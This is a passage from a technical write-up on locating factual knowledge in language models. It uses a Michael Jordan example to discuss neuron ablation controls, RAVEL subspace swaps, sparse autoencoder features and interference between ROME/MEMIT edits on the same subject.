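3. Record the loss on A with wordings that played no part in step 1.
4. Record the loss on other facts about the same entity.
5. Ablate the same neurons at the end of other entities' names, and record the loss on the same relation.

New wordings are essential in step 3 because selecting the neurons with the largest measured effects also selects for noise that exaggerates those effects. With the noise above and only one wording, the effects of the 100 most harmful neurons would add up to about −3.2 on that wording, even if none had a connection with fact A that held across wordings. Their expected total on a new wording would then be zero.

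If the group does harm fact A, there are four possible outcomes. Here "harmed" means harmed more than by random groups of neurons.

| Other facts about Jordan | Same relation, other athletes | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmed | Unharmed | Neurons specific to this fact | Choose neurons for another Jordan fact and measure the loss on A. |
| Harmed | Unharmed | Neurons shared by facts about Jordan | Use the repeated-name prompt to rule out damage to the name itself. |
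| Unharmed | Harmed | Neurons for the relation or the answer | Compare a basketball player with a baseball player. |
| Harmed | Harmed | General damage, or a mixture of neurons | Test a non-factual continuation and split the group. |

If ablating the group harms A no more than ablating random groups does, the test is inconclusive, because the chosen neurons may not matter or other neurons may be able to supply the fact without them.

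The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Ablating a group in which 50 neurons support everything about Jordan and another 50 support basketball for any player would give the same result as ablating 100 neurons that each support both. To distinguish these cases, the researcher could split the group into neurons that fire for many athletes and neurons that fire for few, then ablate each set on its own.

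A group test can also wrongly suggest sharing if k is too large. If only 30 neurons matter for Jordan's sport, a group of 100 includes 70 others, and some of those may matter for his draft year. Ablating the group would then impair recall of his draft year even though the two facts share no neurons. Running the test with k at 10, 30, 100 and 300 helps, because real sharing should already appear in the smaller groups.

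Single-neuron effects are also an imperfect guide to which neurons matter together. *MIB* reports a related problem for connections between model components. In a task that requires choosing between two names, it ranked connections by their exact individual effects and kept the highest-ranked ones. It then scored how far the reduced model's behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 for a perfect match. The score was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, not far from the 0.72 for randomly chosen connections. *MIB* used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain the poor result in Qwen.

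It may help to choose neurons whose effects have the same sign in every wording. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that resampled the data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. The team also made two other changes to the selection. With all three changes, its results were close to those of a strong existing method in eight of nine comparisons, and sometimes slightly better, but much worse in the ninth.

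### Matching the random groups

Tests need random groups of neurons for comparison because disabling almost any set of neurons can lower the probability of the correct answer. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-J, using about 15 knowledge neurons for each fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer in 72.4% of cases, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it in 82.6%. Doubling the activations raised the probability in 85.1% of cases for the knowledge neurons and 72.3% for the random ones.

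Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. Their percentages support this only weakly, because they measure how often the probability fell, not how far. A random group that lowers the probability from 0.900 to 0.899 counts the same as a group that lowers it to 0.1. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* measured the size of the fall in BERT and found that ablating neurons chosen by contribution lowered the probability far more than ablating those chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues' result still shows that a fall in probability means little without a comparison.

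The random groups should resemble the chosen group in every way except their connection with the fact. For each chosen neuron, the researcher draws another from the same layer whose activation changes by a similar amount under ablation. It is better to match the length of the output vector too, because the activation change and the vector's length together determine how far the ablation moves the residual stream.

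Random neurons may still be an unfair control. The vectors that 100 random neurons add to the stream point in nearly unrelated directions, so if each has length 1, their sum has a length of about 10. If the chosen neurons' vectors point in similar directions, their sum could be several times longer. The researcher should report how far each group moves the stream in total. If the chosen group moves it much further, a fairer control is to add a random vector as long as the chosen group's sum.

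With 199 random groups, the chance that an unrelated group would do more damage than all of them is 1 in 200. The random groups also provide a way to compare facts:

carry-over = (loss on B − random loss on B) / (loss on A − random loss on A).

If the chosen group lowers the log probabilities of A and B by 2.0 and 0.9, and random groups lower them by 0.3 and 0.5, the carry-over is (0.9 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.3), or about 24%. A low value may mean only that B depends little on the name. Choosing a group for B and measuring the loss on A is also worthwhile.

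Such comparisons can be unstable, as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders shows. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that zeroes the features most relevant to one category, then compares the damage to a classifier for that category with the damage to classifiers for others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated this test five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. With 50 features, the score averaged only 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. With 500 features, the score was much more stable, but it fell as the autoencoders received more training, when a measure of quality should rise. It is therefore worth repeating a group ablation with different wordings and group sizes.

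### Directions that no neuron matches

Two facts can depend on different directions in activation space even when they depend on the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations p and q, and later layers compute Jordan's sport from p + q and his draft year from p − q. If p = 3 and q = 1, the sport signal is 4 and the year signal is 2. Setting p to zero changes them to 1 and −1, and setting q to zero changes them to 3 and 3, so each neuron affects both facts. But lowering both p and q by 1 reduces the sport signal to 2 and leaves the year signal at 2, because a change along the direction in which p and q change equally affects only the sport signal.

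A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions. To test whether one holds a particular attribute, researchers replace only the part of an entity's vector that lies in the subspace:

new vector = h(Paris) + P[h(Tokyo) − h(Paris)],

where h is the residual stream on the last token of the name and P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace. If the subspace holds the continent and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still expect its inhabitants to speak French.

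*RAVEL* measures this with two scores. The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes for which the answer stays correct. The disentanglement score is their average. An intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, because it changes neither the chosen attribute nor the others.

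The original study used Llama2-7B and compared learned subspaces with masks that select individual coordinates of the residual stream. It calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons of the Jordan experiment. Averaged over the five types of entity, the best mask scored 53.9% on new prompts about familiar entities, only slightly better than doing nothing. The best subspace scored 65.6%, and replacing the whole vector scored 39.5%.

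Both methods were trained to change the chosen attribute and leave the others alone. The tests on Nobel laureates used new prompts.

| Attribute | Coordinates: cause | Coordinates: isolation | Subspace: cause | Subspace: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 65.7% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 90.2% |
| Country of birth | 54.2% | 65.8% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| Gender | 72.0% | 91.6% | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| Award year | 20.6% | 38.6% | 27.4% | 80.2% |
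| Birth year | 2.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% | 83.9% |

The subspaces mainly improve isolation, meaning that changing one attribute disturbs the others less. For the award year, the mask rarely produced the other laureate's year and usually disturbed the other attributes. The subspace was only slightly better at changing the year but disturbed the other attributes much less. Facts about one person can therefore be fairly separate in the residual stream even when they overlap in its individual coordinates.

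Subspaces have this advantage partly because they are more flexible than masks. A mask has one setting for each of the 4,096 coordinates, whereas each direction in a subspace can combine all of them. The best subspaces often had 512 or 2,048 dimensions, and 2,048 is half the stream's dimensions.

Learned subspaces can also overfit to the people in the training data. For laureates absent from training, the cause score fell from 72.8% to 28.0% for country of birth and from 12.3% to 2.0% for birth year. A linear classifier also overfit. It identified every attribute almost perfectly for laureates in its training data, but for new ones it got the field right 82% of the time and the birth year 1% of the time.

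All five supervised methods did poorly at separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The model may store each pair together, or it may infer a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country would also change the language. Another overlap came from the scoring, because time zone names often begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". When training rewarded only a change of continent, the resulting subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

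The separation also increased in later layers. For a city's country, the isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Hash and lookup predicts something like this, because a common code for the name would come before the separate attributes. But the result is only for cities in one model, and the gradual rise could have other causes.

### Later work with RAVEL

Later studies mostly support learned directions over individual coordinates. *MIB*, which draws on RAVEL for one of its tasks, found that learned subspaces worked best overall and that sparse autoencoder features had no advantage over plain coordinates. But a mask over coordinates did slightly better than a subspace at finding the carried digit in Gemma-2's addition.

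Arad and colleagues report that a team later improved on MIB's results with low-dimensional and non-linear maps, so attributes may not always lie in flat subspaces. A more flexible map is more likely to change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, so it needs stricter tests on new entities.

The balance between changing one attribute and preserving the others also depends on the training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* sampled examples about a city's language five times as often as examples about its other attributes. A different ratio could give a different subspace, in which the attributes appear more or less separate.

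Learned directions can show that two facts can change independently, which a correlation between neurons cannot, but they don't show which neurons supplied the facts. One neuron's output vector can have components in both the sport's subspace and the draft year's, so facts can be separate in the stream and still come from the same neuron. To check, a researcher could ablate each neuron and measure how much of the resulting change in the stream lies in each subspace. If the same neurons contribute strongly to both, the facts share neurons even though their directions are separate.

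A swap may also succeed when the subspace holds only part of the information the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few features can alter an answer even when many others carry the same concept. The researcher should therefore also replace the subspace's content with its average. If the model still outputs the fact, the subspace does not contain all the information the model uses.

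### Sparse autoencoder features

Learning a subspace requires the researcher to name the attribute in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the model's activations without labels, and approximates each activation vector as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is its activation. Most of the activations are zero on any one token. A feature resembles a neuron in having one activation and one fixed vector, but it can combine many neurons, as the sport direction did in the two-neuron example.

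In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared such features with knowledge neurons in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. Using facts from ParaRel, they set the selected units to zero and measured the share of the correct answer's probability that disappeared. Zeroing features of the residual stream after the MLP removed about 85%, compared with about 45% for neurons. Zeroing only the most active feature removed about 60%, roughly three times as much as zeroing a single neuron.

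The features were also easier to interpret. A language model predicted when each unit would be active, and the average correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.6 for features and about 0.15 for neurons. In another test, the team varied the proportion of facts that belonged to five chosen relations. As the proportion rose, the features associated with those relations became steadily more active. Neuron activations changed little and were well above zero even when none of the facts belonged to the relations.

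The comparison of ablation effects is somewhat biased against neurons, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, whereas a neuron contributes only one vector. Features of the MLP activations are a closer match, and ablating them still removed more than 75% of the probability. But ablating even one feature changes many neurons at once. A fair comparison would require interventions that move the residual stream by the same distance.

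The ablation method may also exaggerate the features' effects. Chen and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Since the reconstruction is approximate, part of the damage may come from its errors. Subtracting each chosen feature's contribution, fd, from the original vector would avoid introducing these errors.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features help to erase facts. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private details, each worded six ways, then removed weights associated with the chosen neurons or features. The feature-based method erased about 80% of the details, compared with 65% for the neuron-based method, and worked much better on new wordings (about 70% versus 25%). It also left about 70% of answers to unrelated questions correct, compared with about 20% for the neuron-based method.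 This is useful evidence about side effects, but a model may store details from brief additional training differently from facts it learned originally.

These experiments don't test whether facts about one entity share features, because the team grouped its facts by relation. A researcher could test this by applying the Jordan procedure to features instead of neurons, still on the last name token. If ablating one feature damaged nearly all the facts about Jordan, that would suggest that the model represents him as a unit, even if ablating any single neuron didn't have that effect.

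Such a feature could also be an artifact of the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can use fewer active features if its "pig" feature also represents "mammal" and its "mammal" feature doesn't activate for pigs. A "Michael Jordan" feature could absorb "plays basketball" in the same way. Ablating it would then remove both his identity and his sport, even if the model had produced them with separate neurons.

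An autoencoder may also split one attribute across many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used RAVEL's procedure to find the smallest sets of features that control attributes. From 5,000 starting records, it selected 12,900 features with one type of autoencoder, 3,654 with another and 2,828 with a third, so the number of features that appear to support an attribute depends partly on the autoencoder.

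It is harder to check whether an autoencoder has found the right features. In Chanin's audit, an autoencoder with about 65,000 features had a RAVEL disentanglement score of 0.706, which varied by only about 0.001 between repeated runs. But Chanin could not check the score against known features, because RAVEL only works on a real language model, whose true features are unknown. If Jordan's facts share a feature in two differently trained autoencoders, the result is less likely to be an artifact of the autoencoder.

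### Editing several facts about one subject

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example that LeBron James plays for a different team. They treat part of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key, k, is the list of neuron activations on the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several random texts placed before the name. The value, v, is the vector the layer should output to produce the new answer.

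If W is the matrix of the neurons' output vectors, the layer's output is Wk. The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k),

which makes W′k equal to v. ROME and MEMIT use more elaborate versions that try to protect other knowledge.

Now suppose a second edit has key k₂ and value v₂. If the two keys have equal length and cosine similarity c, the second edit changes the layer's output for the first key by

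c(v₂ − W′k₂).

When c is 0, the first edit is unaffected. When c is 1, the keys are identical and the output for the first key becomes v₂. The model then keeps the first new answer only if v₂ also supports it.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of interference in practice. The researchers built a dataset of 4,503 subjects, with an average of 4.9 facts each, and used it to test six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, performed much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different subject. The first edit in a sequence also held up less well if the last edit had the same subject.

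Duan and colleagues measured the keys for MEMIT on GPT-J. Two facts about the same subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. They attribute the interference to the methods' heavy reliance on the subject.

The keys are nearly identical because the activations on a name are the same whatever fact the rest of the prompt is about. This would be true under both single-step detokenization and hash and lookup, so it does not show that the original facts share neurons.

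Suppose neurons 1 to 50 supply Jordan's sport and neurons 51 to 100 supply his draft year. All 100 fire on his name, so both facts have the same key. The edit formula changes each neuron's output vector in proportion to its activation, so editing the sport also changes the neurons that supply the draft year, and a later edit to the draft year changes the neurons that supply the sport. The edits interfere even though the original facts used separate neurons.

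The other three editing methods showed little extra interference on facts about one subject, which is some evidence that the problem comes from how ROME and MEMIT edit. But those methods were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

An edit can also succeed in a place that has little to do with where the model originally stored the fact. Huang and colleagues found that ROME worked about as well in other layers of GPT-J as in layer 5, where it normally makes its edits. The edit may override the old answer before the model outputs it.

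Edits are more informative about sharing if the researcher also measures unedited facts. For example, one could change Jordan's sport and then test the state where he went to college and the film he starred in. A control edit would use the same key and change the weights by the same amount, but alter only a non-factual continuation such as "Michael Jordan walked into the room". If editing the sport damages the other facts much more than the control does, the edited weights probably matter for those facts too. A correlation between temporary ablation effects cannot establish this. The test should leave out facts that depend on the sport, such as his league, because those might reasonably change with it.
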